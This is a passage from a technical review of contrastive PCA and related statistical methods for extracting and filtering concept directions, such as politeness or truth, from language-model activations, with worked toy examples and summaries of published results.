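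The distinction also matters in real data. De Oliveira and colleagues compared pancreatic cells from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Discriminant analysis did not separate the two groups. A contrastive method revealed two clusters among the diabetic cells, possibly because the disease takes more than one form. The healthy cells did not cluster along the same directions.

Abid and colleagues call their method unsupervised because it needs no labels within the target data. Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025), in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition*, criticize a descendant of the method on this point, arguing that sorting the data into two sets already amounts to labelling it. The objection seems fair when the goal is a concept direction, because the researcher's idea of the concept influences the choice of background, and a different background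 would give a different "concept" from the same target data.

### Why α often has to be larger than 1

In *An Online Algorithm for Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues (2022) found that values of α above 1 often worked better in practice, and knew of no theory that explained it. The digits experiment, for example, used α = 2. In theory, α = 1 looks like the right choice, because if the target data is signal plus noise, the background data is noise alone, and signal and noise are uncorrelated, then C_X − C_Y is exactly the covariance of the signal.

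De Oliveira and colleagues offer an explanation based on sampling error. Researchers have to estimate both covariances from limited data, and the error is largest in the directions with the most variance. For normally distributed data, the standard error of a variance σ² estimated from n examples is about σ²√(2/n), which is proportional to the variance.

Setting the background weight α above 1 penalises high-variance directions enough to cover their sampling error. With 1,000 examples in each dataset and a topic axis with a variance of 9 in both, the true difference in variance is zero, but the estimated difference has a standard error of 9√(4/1000), or 0.57. For a subtle concept with a variance of 0.4 in the target and 0.2 in the background, the true difference is only 0.2. At α = 1, the topic axis could easily rank first through sampling error, and with a hundred such axes, one of them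 almost certainly would. At α = 1.2, the expected weighted difference for the topic axis falls to −1.8, nearly three standard errors below zero, while the concept's is still positive at 0.16.

De Oliveira and colleagues showed this with simulated data in 100 dimensions, numbered in order of decreasing variance. One dataset had extra variance in dimensions 71 and 72, and the other in dimensions 81 and 82. With 100,000 samples, subtracting one covariance from the other identified these dimensions. With 1,000 samples, the errors in the high-variance dimensions were larger than the real differences. Setting α = 2 recovered dimensions 71 and 72, but other weights gave wrong answers that looked equally plausible.

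The range of weights that work can be very narrow. In a second simulation, the first dataset had extra variance in dimensions 19 and 92, so one weight had to work for both a high-variance direction and a very low-variance one. A weight of 2.6 gave the correct solution, but 2.2 and 3.0 did not, and De Oliveira and colleagues could tell which solution was correct only because they had generated the data.

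Large weights also make the bottom of the ranking misleading. Once α exceeds 1, a shared direction with a large variance gets a strongly negative eigenvalue even if it varies equally in both datasets, so the most negative eigenvalues do not necessarily correspond to directions that vary more in the background. For example, topic in the toy model has an entry of −9 at α = 2.

More data reduces the sampling error. Abid and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the error in the estimated component shrinks at the rate

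√(d / min(n, m))

The error depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so extra target examples do not help much if the background is small. Quadrupling both datasets halves the error. For the digits, with 5,000 images in each set, the formula gives 0.40. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, it gives 2.0 with 1,000 examples in each set, and reaching 0.40 would take about 26,000 in each. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the data, so these numbers are useful only for comparison.

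### Choosing α automatically

Abid and colleagues do not try to find one best weight. Their automatic procedure reduces a long list of weights to a few candidates:

1. Run contrastive PCA with 40 values of α, spaced logarithmically between 0.1 and 1,000.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair of resulting subspaces by multiplying the cosines of the principal angles between them. For k = 1 this is just the cosine of the angle between two lines.
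3. Group similar subspaces into clusters.
4. Return the most central subspace of each cluster, along with its α.

The researcher then looks at a scatterplot for each candidate and picks one. On the toy model with k = 1, eight of the 40 weights give the topic axis, eight give the concept axis and 24 give the noise axis. The procedure would return all three axes without indicating which one is the concept.

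De Oliveira and colleagues show how the choice of the weight α can go wrong, using photographs of men's faces. The target contained happy and angry faces, and the background contained neutral faces of the same people. The procedure returned α = 0.2 and α = 1.7. At 0.2 the faces formed two clusters, but these reflected skin colour, which should vary equally in both sets. At 1.7 the components captured the eyebrows and the area around the mouth, and the first component separated happy from angry faces. The clusters were cleaner at 0.2, so a researcher without labels could easily have chosen the wrong weight.

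The proposed weights also depend on k, the number of dimensions requested. De Oliveira and colleagues applied the procedure to recordings of rats' brain activity, comparing activity after the rats explored a track with activity before. When they requested all 48 dimensions, the proposed weights included 0.4 and 942.7, neither of which revealed any structure related to the track. When they requested two, the proposed weights included 1.4, which revealed track-related structure.

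One argument for the procedure is that the data may contain more than one pattern worth finding. Abid and colleagues built a dataset with four groups, in which a moderate weight separated the groups one way, a higher weight separated them another way, and a weight in between separated all four. The procedure is therefore useful for exploring unfamiliar data, but less useful to someone who needs one particular concept and has no labels for checking the candidates.

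Carilli, Jackson and Pachter (2025), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I*, report that the original contrastive PCA software first uses ordinary PCA to reduce data with more than 1,000 dimensions to 1,000. This step led to a poor result on a problem with 1,200 dimensions. Most language models have activations with more than 1,000 dimensions, so the step could remove a concept with little variance before the software subtracts the background covariance.

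### Ratios instead of differences

An alternative is to divide the variances. The direction with the highest ratio of target to background variance maximises

vᵀC_Xv / vᵀC_Yv

which is a Rayleigh quotient. The length of v cancels, so one can fix vᵀC_Yv = 1 and maximise the numerator. The Lagrangian is

L = vᵀC_Xv − λ(vᵀC_Yv − 1)

Setting its gradient to zero gives

C_Xv = λC_Yv

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard numerical software can solve. Multiplying on the left by vᵀ shows that λ is the ratio of the variances. Carilli and colleagues call the method ρPCA. The same equation appears in discriminant analysis and in a popular method for filtering brain signals.

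In generalized contrastive PCA, de Oliveira and colleagues offer several ratios, including the symmetric form (A − B)/(A + B), where A is the target variance and B the background variance. The corresponding equation is

(C_X − C_Y)v = μ(C_X + C_Y)v

Their software takes a square root M of C_X + C_Y, finds the eigenvectors u of M⁻¹(C_X − C_Y)M⁻¹, and sets v = M⁻¹u. Woller and colleagues point out that this is the generalised eigenvalue problem in another form. Substituting u = Mv and multiplying on the left by M gives the equation above.

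When C_Y is invertible, the two ratios give the same directions in the same order. Rearranging the symmetric equation gives C_Xv = λC_Yv, where λ = (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) increases with μ. The symmetric form has a convenient scale, from −1 for variation found only in the background to 1 for variation found only in the target.

In the toy model, the ratio A/B is 1 for topic, 4 for the concept and 1 for noise. The symmetric form gives 0, 0.6 and 0. Both rank the concept first, and neither requires choosing α. Sampling error is also less of a problem for high-variance directions, because dividing by the variance cancels the error's growth with variance. Rescaling the background changes every ratio by the same factor, so the order stays the same, whereas in contrastive PCA, doubling every background activation would have the same effect as multiplying α by four.

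Carilli and colleagues describe contrastive PCA as an approximation to A/B, derived by a first-order expansion that assumes the target variance hardly changes near the best direction. For the first component, contrastive PCA returns exactly the same direction when α is set to λ₁, the highest ratio that any direction achieves. This is because vᵀC_Xv − λ₁vᵀC_Yv is zero for the best direction and no greater than zero for all others. In the toy model, λ₁ is 4, just below the upper limit of 4.03.

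Carilli and colleagues simulated 1,000 target and 1,000 background points in 30 dimensions, with one direction of variation that only the target had. Maximizing the ratio found that direction, and they conclude that contrastive PCA fails on this data for every α. That can't be true of the first component, since α = λ₁ gives the same answer as the ratio. They ran the original software with its default settings, which returned results for α = 0, 0.28, 5.99 and 129.15, with nothing between 0.28 and 5.99. The simulation is better evidence against the automatic choice of α than against subtraction itself. Maximizing the ratio directly avoids the search for α, and it took seconds instead of almost two minutes on a dataset with 10,000 samples and 1,000 dimensions.

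### What the ratio costs

A ratio of variances doesn't reflect how large they are. If the noise axis has a variance of 0.05 in the target and 0.01 in the background, its ratio is 5, which is higher than the concept's 4, even though the noise is far too small to matter. Contrastive PCA at α = 1 subtracts the variances instead, giving 0.04 for the noise and 3 for the concept.

The ratio can also return a direction that is good for reading a concept but bad for adding it. Suppose the target covariance is the background covariance plus variation along one concept direction c, so that C_X = C_Y + s·ccᵀ for some s > 0. At α = 1, subtraction leaves s·ccᵀ, whose first eigenvector is c. The direction that maximizes the ratio is proportional to C_Y⁻¹c, which has the same form as the weights in discriminant analysis. In the earlier classifier example, the ratio would give the classifier's direction,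 whose cosine with the concept direction is only 0.77.

Golkar and colleagues show that the ratio maximises the signal relative to the noise, which explains the resemblance. Multiplying the ratio's direction by C_Y recovers the concept direction. Contrastive PCA has a milder version of the problem when α is above 1. In the same example, with s = 10 and α = 2, the cosine is 0.93. A higher α protects against sampling error but tilts the direction away from the concept.

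The ratio's directions are usually not perpendicular. They satisfy vᵢᵀC_Yvⱼ = 0 rather than vᵢᵀvⱼ = 0, so WWᵀ is not a projector even if each column has length one. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) span the whole plane, so projecting onto their span should leave every vector unchanged, but WWᵀ scales one direction by a factor of 1.6 and another by a factor of 0.4. Computing an orthonormal basis for the span of the k chosen directions fixes this.

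De Oliveira and colleagues also provide versions that force each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones during the search, and these gave almost identical results on their brain recordings. Woller and colleagues doubt that this constraint is wise in general. These versions alternate between the highest and lowest ratios, so a noisy direction found early could restrict the search for a real one. Woller and colleagues also note that the directions in the brain recordings were nearly perpendicular to begin with, which makes them a weak test. Computing perpendicular axes after the search avoids the risk from noisy directions because it doesn't change the span.

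The most serious difficulty for neural networks is a shortage of examples. A set of m centred activations spans at most m − 1 dimensions, so with 500 background examples and 4,096 dimensions, the estimated background variance is exactly zero in at least 3,597 dimensions, and the ratio A/B has no upper limit there. De Oliveira and colleagues' software discards the dimensions in which neither dataset varies, but with 500 target examples, this normally still leaves a 499-dimensional space in which the target varies and the background sample does not. Every direction in that space scores the maximum of 1 on the symmetric form, so the method cannot rank them.

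The problem can remain even when there are more examples than dimensions. If the background is pure noise with a variance of 1 in each of 500 dimensions, the estimated variance from 1,000 examples will typically be only about 0.09 in some direction. An independent target set with the same true covariance would have a variance of about 1 along that direction, giving a target-to-background ratio above 11 even though the two datasets do not really differ.

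The usual fix is to add a small constant δ to the background variance in every direction, replacing C_Y with C_Y + δI. Carilli and colleagues recommend this when there are more dimensions than examples. Golkar and colleagues instead take a weighted average of C_Y and the identity matrix. The two versions give the same subspaces for matching settings, because the change in overall scale that Carilli and colleagues object to in the average does not affect the directions.

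Adding δ gives the ratio a parameter again, but δ needs less precise tuning than α. In the toy model with the larger target noise of 0.05, the concept comes first for any δ between about 0.0025 and 5.4, a factor of about 2,000. Contrastive PCA works for α between 0.625 and 3.99, a factor of about six. Golkar and colleagues found a similar pattern on artificial data, digits over natural images, and the mouse proteins, where more settings of the regularised ratio than of α gave over 90% accuracy in telling the groups apart. If δ is too large, the differences in background variance no longer matter, and the method becomes ordinary PCA on the target data, with topic first.

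## Using several contexts or matched pairs

Contrastive PCA compares one target set with one background set, but researchers often know more about their data. They may know which language, genre or dataset each activation came from, or be able to pair texts that match in some respects and differ in others. This information can help separate directions that a single covariance matrix leaves mixed together, sometimes without labels for the concept itself.

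### Contexts that share directions

Suppose a researcher has activations from several known contexts, such as emails, manuals and forum posts. Wang, Bhate and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-context principal component analysis*, model the covariance matrix of context i as

Σ_i = A B_i Aᵀ

The columns of A are unit vectors that all the contexts share. B_i is a diagonal matrix of non-negative context loadings, which give the variance each direction contributes in context i. The researcher does not specify in advance which contexts share which directions. A direction with a large loading in emails and forum posts but almost none in manuals would be a reasonable candidate for politeness.

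The columns of A need not be perpendicular. Ordinary PCA has to make its components perpendicular because a single covariance matrix does not determine them otherwise. If Σ = ABAᵀ, then replacing AB^½ with AB^½Q, for any rotation Q, gives the same Σ. A second context removes this ambiguity. When A is square and all the matrices are invertible,

Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ = A(B₁B₂⁻¹)A⁻¹

so the columns of A are the eigenvectors of Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of the loadings. These ratios have to differ. A second context in which every direction simply has twice the variance adds no information.

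For example, let topic be the direction (1, 0) and politeness the direction (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. Topic has a loading of 4 in the first context and 1 in the second, and politeness has the reverse. PCA on the pooled data gives a first component halfway between the two, about 27 degrees from each. The eigenvectors of Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalues 4 and ¼, so they recover both directions.

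With two contexts, this method is the variance ratio from the previous section, except that it returns the direction to add to an activation instead of the one used to read it. Wang and colleagues read activations with the pseudo-inverse of A. In the example, this gives the vector (0, 1.25) for reading politeness, so topic doesn't affect the score. A dot product with (0.6, 0.8) would instead give a pure topic vector (1, 0) a politeness score of 0.6.

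With more contexts and limited data, no A fits every covariance matrix exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore stack the k matrices into a three-dimensional array, or tensor, and approximate it with r terms:

T ≈ Σ a_j ⊗ a_j ⊗ b_j, for j = 1 to r

Each term combines one direction a_j with the list b_j of its loadings in the k contexts. The algorithm first compresses the tensor, then finds the directions by repeated multiplication, removing each one before looking for the next. Finally, it fits nonnegative loadings by least squares. The researcher has to choose only r. Three of the 13 methods tested were accurate in simulations with 50 contexts and 60 directions in 100 dimensions, and this was the fastest of them. The other two took about 30 and 300 times as long.

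Like contrastive PCA, multi-context PCA ignores differences between averages, so it will not find politeness if one context is uniformly polite and another uniformly rude. It can, however, find directions along which contexts differ in variance but not in average. In lung tumours, Wang and colleagues found a component along which cells varied more in patients with later-stage cancer, although the cells' average position did not predict the stage.

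### Digits in three contexts, and the word "human"

Wang and colleagues extended the digits-on-grass test to three contexts of 10,000 images each. The first contained only photographs of grass and clouds. They added a 0 and a 2 to each photograph in the second context, and a 1 and a 2 in the third, giving each digit a random strength between zero and full. The proportions of grass and clouds also differed between contexts.

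With r = 17, the method recovered images of all three digits. The 0 had a high loading only in the second context, the 1 only in the third, and the 2 in both. PCA on the combined data did not produce clear digits, and only one of the alternative tensor methods did. The random strengths probably made the task easier, because they made each digit contribute variance and not just a constant shift.

They also applied the method to a language model. Using BERT, they computed embeddings of the word "human" in sentences from Project Gutenberg, a library of older books, and grouped the sentences by twenty-year period between 1800 and 1900 and by whether the work was science or fiction. Of the ten components they requested, most appeared in only one of the two forms, but two appeared in both:

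- One component contrasted sentences that question human nature with sentences that take it for granted. Its loading was high in fiction from 1800 to 1820 and then in science from 1820 to 1840.
- The other contrasted humans as natural objects, alongside geology and geography, with humans as holders of rights and social relations. It appeared in science first and in fiction from 1880 to 1900. One work from 1859 scored especially high, a magazine article by Thomas Henry Huxley about Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

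PCA with 50 components on science, on fiction or on everything together did not reproduce either component. Wang and colleagues interpret the loadings as a debate that moved from fiction to science and back. This is plausible, but about ten loadings per component can't show that one group of writers influenced another. They named the components by reading the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences. Their "science" texts included works catalogued under philosophy or ethics. The study describes how the embeddings vary but doesn't test whether BERT uses these directions.

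### Pairs that share only the concept

Another approach is to pair examples that share only the concept, such as two equally polite requests on unrelated topics. This reverses the matched pairs described earlier, in which the topic stayed the same and the politeness changed.

Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, write the two members as

x = s + b + e

x⁺ = s + b′ + e′

where s is the shared concept part, b and b′ are backgrounds, and e and e′ are noise. All the parts have mean zero and are independent of one another. Multiplying x by x⁺ᵀ gives nine terms, and eight of them multiply two independent parts, so they average to zero. Only the concept remains:

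E[xx⁺ᵀ] = E[ssᵀ]

An ordinary covariance would also contain E[bbᵀ], because each background is multiplied by itself. With n pairs as the rows of X and X⁺, the estimate is

S⁺ = (XᵀX⁺ + X⁺ᵀX) / 2n

and PCA+ takes its top k eigenvectors. Expanding the products shows that S⁺ is also the covariance of the pair averages, (x + x⁺)/2, minus the covariance of the half-differences, (x − x⁺)/2. PCA+ is therefore contrastive PCA with α = 1, using the half-differences as the background. Wu and colleagues list this form of contrastive PCA as a separate baseline and find it unstable, but it is the same calculation.

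The backgrounds cancel only on average. Suppose the concept has a variance of 10 along its direction, the background has a variance of 500 along another, and there are 1,000 pairs. The true covariance between b and b′ is zero, but its estimate has a standard error of 500/√1000, or about 15.8. The estimate will exceed 10 in roughly a quarter of samples, and PCA+ will then rank the background first.

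More pairs solve this problem if the number of dimensions d stays fixed. If d grows along with n, another error remains, because the background also correlates by chance with the noise in each of the d dimensions. Wu and colleagues analyse the case of one concept direction with variance λ_s, one background direction with variance λ_b, and noise of variance 1 in every dimension. As n and d grow with d/n approaching c, the squared cosine between the first PCA+ component and the true concept direction is at most

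2λ_s / √(cλ_b)

With λ_s = 10, c = 1 and λ_b = 40,000, the bound is 0.1, so the cosine cannot exceed 0.32. With λ_b = 500, the bound is 0.89, which rules out very little. The bound therefore proves failure only for very strong backgrounds, although with limited data PCA+ can fail with much weaker ones.

### Dividing by the total variance

PCA++ adds the constraint that the k projected coordinates must have the identity matrix as their covariance:

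maximise tr(VᵀS⁺V) subject to VᵀSV = I, where S = XᵀX/n

This leads to the generalised eigenvalue problem S⁺v = λSv. For each direction, λ is the covariance between the two members of a pair divided by the variance of the first member, so it is roughly their correlation. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the concept scores 10/11, or 0.91, with noise included. The background's chance covariance of 15.8 gives it a score of 15.8/501, or 0.03. Making the background stronger increases both the numerator and the denominator, so it no longer gives the background an advantage.

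Dividing by the variance creates the same problem as in the previous section, because directions with almost no estimated variance can get huge scores. Wu and colleagues therefore keep only the top s components of S. In simulations with 1,000 pairs, results without this truncation became erratic once d was about as large as n, and setting s = 2 fixed this.

The truncation assumes that the concept is among the top s ordinary principal components. If a subtle concept ranks 300th in a language model, s has to be at least 300. Wu and colleagues suggest starting with enough components to explain about 90% of the variance, while avoiding components with so little variance that the calculation becomes unstable. Two components were enough in their example with 1,000 dimensions, but the 90% rule would require hundreds because the small noise variances add up.

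The following table shows their errors with five concept directions, five background directions and d = 0.4n. The error is the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces, so 0 is perfect and 1 means at least one direction is completely wrong.

| Background and method | 100 pairs | 500 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, PCA+ | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Strong, PCA++ | 0.304 | 0.225 | 0.212 |
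| Mild, PCA+ | 0.996 | 0.713 | 0.222 |
| Mild, PCA++ | 0.293 | 0.227 | 0.212 |

The theoretical limit for PCA++ here is 0.205, and it depends on the concept's weakest direction but not on the strength of the background.

The evidence from less artificial data is weaker. PCA++ separated digits on grass better than PCA+ did, but according to the paper's appendix, one image in each pair was the digit without any grass. In a test on immune cells, both methods were much better than PCA at bringing together stimulated and unstimulated cells of the same type. Across all cell types, PCA+ did slightly better than PCA++.

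For a concept with two values, pairing adds little. If a researcher has equal numbers of polite and rude texts and pairs them at random within each class, the expected cross-covariance is ¼mmᵀ, where m is the difference between the class means. PCA+ then estimates this difference, and PCA++ without truncation estimates the weights of linear discriminant analysis. Pairs are more useful when the concept has many values or when the researcher knows that two examples match but can't label them. In either case, both methods also treat anything else the two members share, such as a language, as part of the concept.

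### Pairs that differ only in the concept

The same cross-covariance can be used on pairs with opposite values of a concept. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, arrived at it by analysing contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without truth labels to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one.

Let X⁺ and X⁻ contain the centred activations of the two members. Adding the members of a pair should cancel a feature on which they disagree, and subtracting them should double it. Schouten and Bloem compare the variance of these sums and differences with the variance of the original activations. Both comparisons reduce to the eigenvectors of

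X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺

This is the PCA+ matrix up to a constant factor. PCA+ takes the directions with the largest eigenvalues, where the members agree, while a contrastive eigenproblem takes those with the most negative eigenvalues, where they disagree.

Suppose the two members of each pair have the same topic coordinate, either 3 or −3, and opposite concept coordinates, 1 and −1 in either order. Each member also has independent noise with variance 9 along a third axis. The product of the two members' coordinates averages 9 for topic, −1 for the concept and 0 for noise, so the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue is the concept direction. PCA on the differences would return the noise axis, because the differences have a variance of 18 along that axis and only 4 along the concept axis.

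On Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem found a similar advantage at the full stop that ends each statement. For statements about cities, the first principal component of the differences predicted truth with 51% accuracy, compared with 99% for the eigenproblem. For Amazon reviews, the figures were 53% and 93%. Contrast-consistent search did about as well as the eigenproblem on both datasets. On some others, however, its accuracy varied widely between random starts, a problem the eigenproblem avoids because it has one solution.

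The eigenvalues also indicate whether the pairs isolate a single feature, in which case one eigenvalue should stand out, as it did for the Amazon reviews. On COPA, a dataset about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect, two eigenvalues stood out, and contrast-consistent search did little better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the first eigenvector tracked whether the proposed event was pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

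A single large eigenvalue does not prove that the dataset isolates the intended concept. If the polite version of every request is also longer, politeness and length will vary together and produce a single large eigenvalue. Several large eigenvalues are a useful warning that the dataset may not isolate the concept, but even without that warning, a researcher needs some labelled examples to check what the first eigenvector represents.

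### Truth and negation in a shared subspace

Schouten and Bloem also used four versions of each statement about a city, naming the right or wrong country, with or without "not". The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements that named the right country from those that named the wrong one, and the third separated negated statements from the rest. Truth and polarity (whether a statement is negated) therefore share a three-dimensional subspace. Four group averages can differ in at most three independent directions, so the clear meaning of each direction is more informative than the number of directions.

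The result supports earlier work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found a two-dimensional subspace for truth. One direction represents truth in general. The other reverses when a statement contains "not", so it effectively tracks whether the statement names the right country.

Mixing affirmative and negated statements can make the direction that reverses under negation dominate. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) took differences between true and false statements of both kinds in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first uncentred component had a cosine of 0.96 with the reversing direction and only 0.16 with general truth. A direction fitted to affirmative statements alone had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, where it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

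The shared subspace also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general truth direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the general truth direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is probably a transitional stage in the model's processing.

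### A shared direction and a residual for each context

A model may represent a concept differently in different contexts. For example, it may represent truth differently when a statement is negated. *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* (ICLR 2026) introduced Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), which allows for this by splitting a concept into a shared, invariant direction and a separate direction for each context, or "environment".

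Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, give the full method. For an activation h from environment z, the score is

w₀ᵀh + r_zᵀh + b

where w₀ is the shared direction, r_z is the residual for that environment and b is a constant. Both vectors have length one, and each residual is perpendicular to w₀. Training fits them together to predict the concept labels. One term in the loss encourages each residual to predict the label by itself, and an optional term encourages the shared direction to perform equally well in every environment. If the environment of a new example is unknown, the researcher uses w₀ alone.

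In two of their tests, Karlekar and colleagues made the environment a misleading clue. In the refusal data, 95% of the harmful training prompts used role-play or other disguises, while 95% of the harmless ones were direct requests. A probe that only detected disguises would therefore be 95% accurate in training, but only 5% accurate once the researchers reversed the proportions. In the other test, the concept was whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and the environment was whether a relative clause followed that subject.

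| Accuracy after the reversal | Mean difference | Classifier weights | CARE, shared only | CARE, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2, layer 10 | 6.0% | 19.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Singular or plural, Ministral-3B | 6.0% | 7.2% | 79.4% | 6.1% |
| Refusal, Gemma-2B | 44.0% | 46.5% | 81.5% | 43.4% |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 24.0% | 33.6% | 44.5% | 42.0% |

On the singular or plural task, the mean difference detected little except the environment. CARE did much better, though on Qwen it was still worse than guessing. One of its two versions had significantly the highest accuracy in 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data. The baselines included three methods designed to find one direction that works in every environment. However, the main comparison left out the simpler remedy of computing the mean difference within each environment and averaging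 the results, which would remove the effect of the imbalance directly.

Including the residual sometimes made accuracy much worse, possibly because both vectors have length one, so the combined direction is always 45 degrees from the shared one, even if the concept hardly changes between environments. The residual was more helpful for changing the model's behaviour. CARE had the strongest effect on the relative likelihood of the desired text in 19 of the 30 combinations, usually with the residual included, and the mean difference did in the other 11.

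The shared direction also transferred to WildGuard, a safety dataset not used in training. On 400 WildGuard prompts, it detected harmful requests in Gemma-2B with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. To test whether the residuals matter, Karlekar and colleagues suggest swapping them between environments. In artificial data, the swap barely changed accuracy when the shared direction contained the whole concept, but lowered it sharply when the environments had conflicting directions.

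### Regressing on all the labels together

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, treat anything that occurs alongside the concept as another concept with its own label. They collect the labels for all K concepts in a centred matrix Y and the embeddings in a centred matrix Z, and then estimate every direction together by ridge regression:

(YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹YᵀZ/n

Here α is a small penalty, unrelated to the contrast weight, that keeps the estimates stable. Each row of the result estimates how much one concept changes the embedding when the other labelled concepts stay the same.

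Suppose politeness adds (0, 2) to an activation and a business topic adds (6, 0). If 75% of the polite texts and 25% of the other texts are about business, the mean difference for politeness is (3, 2), as in the first two coordinates of the toy model. Regressing the activations on both labels, with a negligible penalty, returns (0, 2) for politeness and (6, 0) for business.

Zhou and Gerych tested the idea on images, using 256 concepts that a language model had labelled. They measured the overlap between directions as the root mean square of their cosines. Joint regression gave an overlap of 0.111, compared with 0.171 for mean differences on the same embeddings. But its directions were hardly better for finding an image from ten of its attributes. The correct image was among the top five results 57.5% of the time, compared with 57.2% for mean differences.

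The full method also trains small networks that transform the embeddings to make the directions more nearly perpendicular. This reduced the overlap to 0.057, slightly below the 0.0625 expected for random directions in 256 dimensions, and raised the success rate to 72.8%. Replacing the regression directions with the closest exactly perpendicular set, without changing the embeddings, raised the success rate only to 65.7%, about half of the gain. The other half came from changing the representation, which researchers cannot do if they want to study a network as it is. Mean differences still detected individual concepts better, with an AUROC of 0.907 compared with 0.868, presumably because concepts that occur together help to predict one another.

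CARE allows a concept's direction to change with the context, whereas the regression assumes that each concept adds the same vector everywhere. With only the labels "true" and "negated", the regression can't represent a truth direction that reverses after "not". The researcher would have to add a label for their combination. The regression also can't correct for unlabelled concepts.

### What data each method needs

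The choice of method depends largely on what the researcher can label or pair.

| Method | Data needed | Example for politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-context PCA | Context labels, with different patterns of variation in each context | Emails, manuals and forum posts, with no politeness labels |
| PCA+ and PCA++ | Pairs with the same value of the concept and independent backgrounds | Two equally polite requests on unrelated topics |
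| Contrastive eigenproblems | Pairs with opposite values of the concept and the same background | One request written politely and rudely |
| CARE | Concept and context labels, with both concept values in every context | Polite and rude texts in each of several languages |
| ConceptBasis | A label for every concept in every example | Texts labelled for politeness, topic, language and length |

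## Filtering a steering vector through a contrastive subspace

Contrastive PCA can also filter an existing mean difference by projecting it onto a contrastive subspace. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a method called contrastive covariance steering.

### From class averages to one added vector

The method needs activations from several classes, such as seven emotions, one of which is the target t. Each prompt contributes one vector, the average of its token activations at a chosen layer.

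1. Compute the average μ_c of each class and the average μ_G of those class averages. The displacement of class c is δ_c = μ_c − μ_G.
2. For each class, compute the scatter S_c, which is the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over the class.
3. Form A = S_t − r S̄, where S̄ is the average scatter of the other classes and r is the contrast weight, written α in the section on contrastive PCA.
4. Put the top k eigenvectors of A into W as columns, and form P = WWᵀ.
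5. Project the target's displacement to get v = Pδ_t.
6. While the model generates text, replace each token's activation h at that layer with h + β‖h‖v/‖v‖.

The strength β is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation. For most AxBench concepts, the best β was 0.5 or more.

The centring in step 1 amounts to a choice of negative examples. With C classes, δ_t is (C − 1)/C times the difference between the target's average and the average of the other classes' averages. Step 6 discards the length, so δ_t steers exactly like a mean difference that uses the other concepts as negatives.

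Step 2 does depart from contrastive PCA, which centres each dataset separately. Here all the classes share one centre, so each scatter includes the displacement of its class:

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ

where Σ_c is the covariance within the class. A direction therefore ranks lower if the other classes vary along it, or if their averages lie far from the centre along it.

If k = 1, v always points along the first eigenvector, and the displacement determines only its sign. For any k, step 6 gives v the same length no matter how much of the displacement remains after the projection, so when almost nothing remains, the method amplifies what is left.

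### When the displacement cancels

With only two classes, t and n, the centre lies halfway between their averages. The displacements are then δ and −δ, where δ is half the mean difference. Multiplying a vector by itself removes the sign, so both scatters contain the same extra term:

S_t = Σ_t + δδᵀ

S_n = Σ_n + δδᵀ

Substituting these into step 3 gives

A = Σ_t − rΣ_n + (1 − r)δδᵀ

For r below 1, a direction ranks higher if it lies close to the displacement. At r = 1, the displacement cancels out and the matrix is the same as in contrastive PCA with α = 1, so the subspace depends only on the variance within each class. For r above 1, a direction ranks lower if it lies close to the displacement.

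In the toy model, δ = (1.5, 1, 0). At r = 1, A = diag(0, 3, 0), so with k = 1 the projector keeps only the concept axis and turns δ into (0, 1, 0), removing the topic component even though it was the larger one. At r = 0, the result has a cosine of 0.98 with the topic axis, and at r = 2 it has a cosine of 0.99 with the concept axis. Above about r = 2.7, the noise axis ranks first, and the projection of δ is zero because δ has no noise component.

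The toy concept has more variance in the target than in the background, and the filter depends on this. Suppose instead that politeness shifts the average without changing the variance, so that its variance is 1 in both sets. At r = 1 every entry of A is zero, and with real data, sampling error would choose the subspace. At any other weight,

A = (1 − r)(Σ + δδᵀ)

which is a multiple of the pooled covariance. Below r = 1 this is ordinary PCA on the pooled data, with a first component that is almost entirely topic. Above r = 1 the order reverses and noise comes first. No weight isolates the concept with k = 1. Keeping two dimensions with r above 1 would work here, because topic is the only thing left to discard, but in a space with 4,096 dimensions, thousands of low-variance directions would rank ahead of the concept.

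Careful data collection could produce this situation by making every polite text equally polite. The plain mean difference may then be the better choice. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that the mean difference matches the linear discriminant analysis direction when the variance within classes is the same in every direction. A researcher can also check how well the positive and negative activations separate along the mean-difference line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that this separation correlates with steering success.

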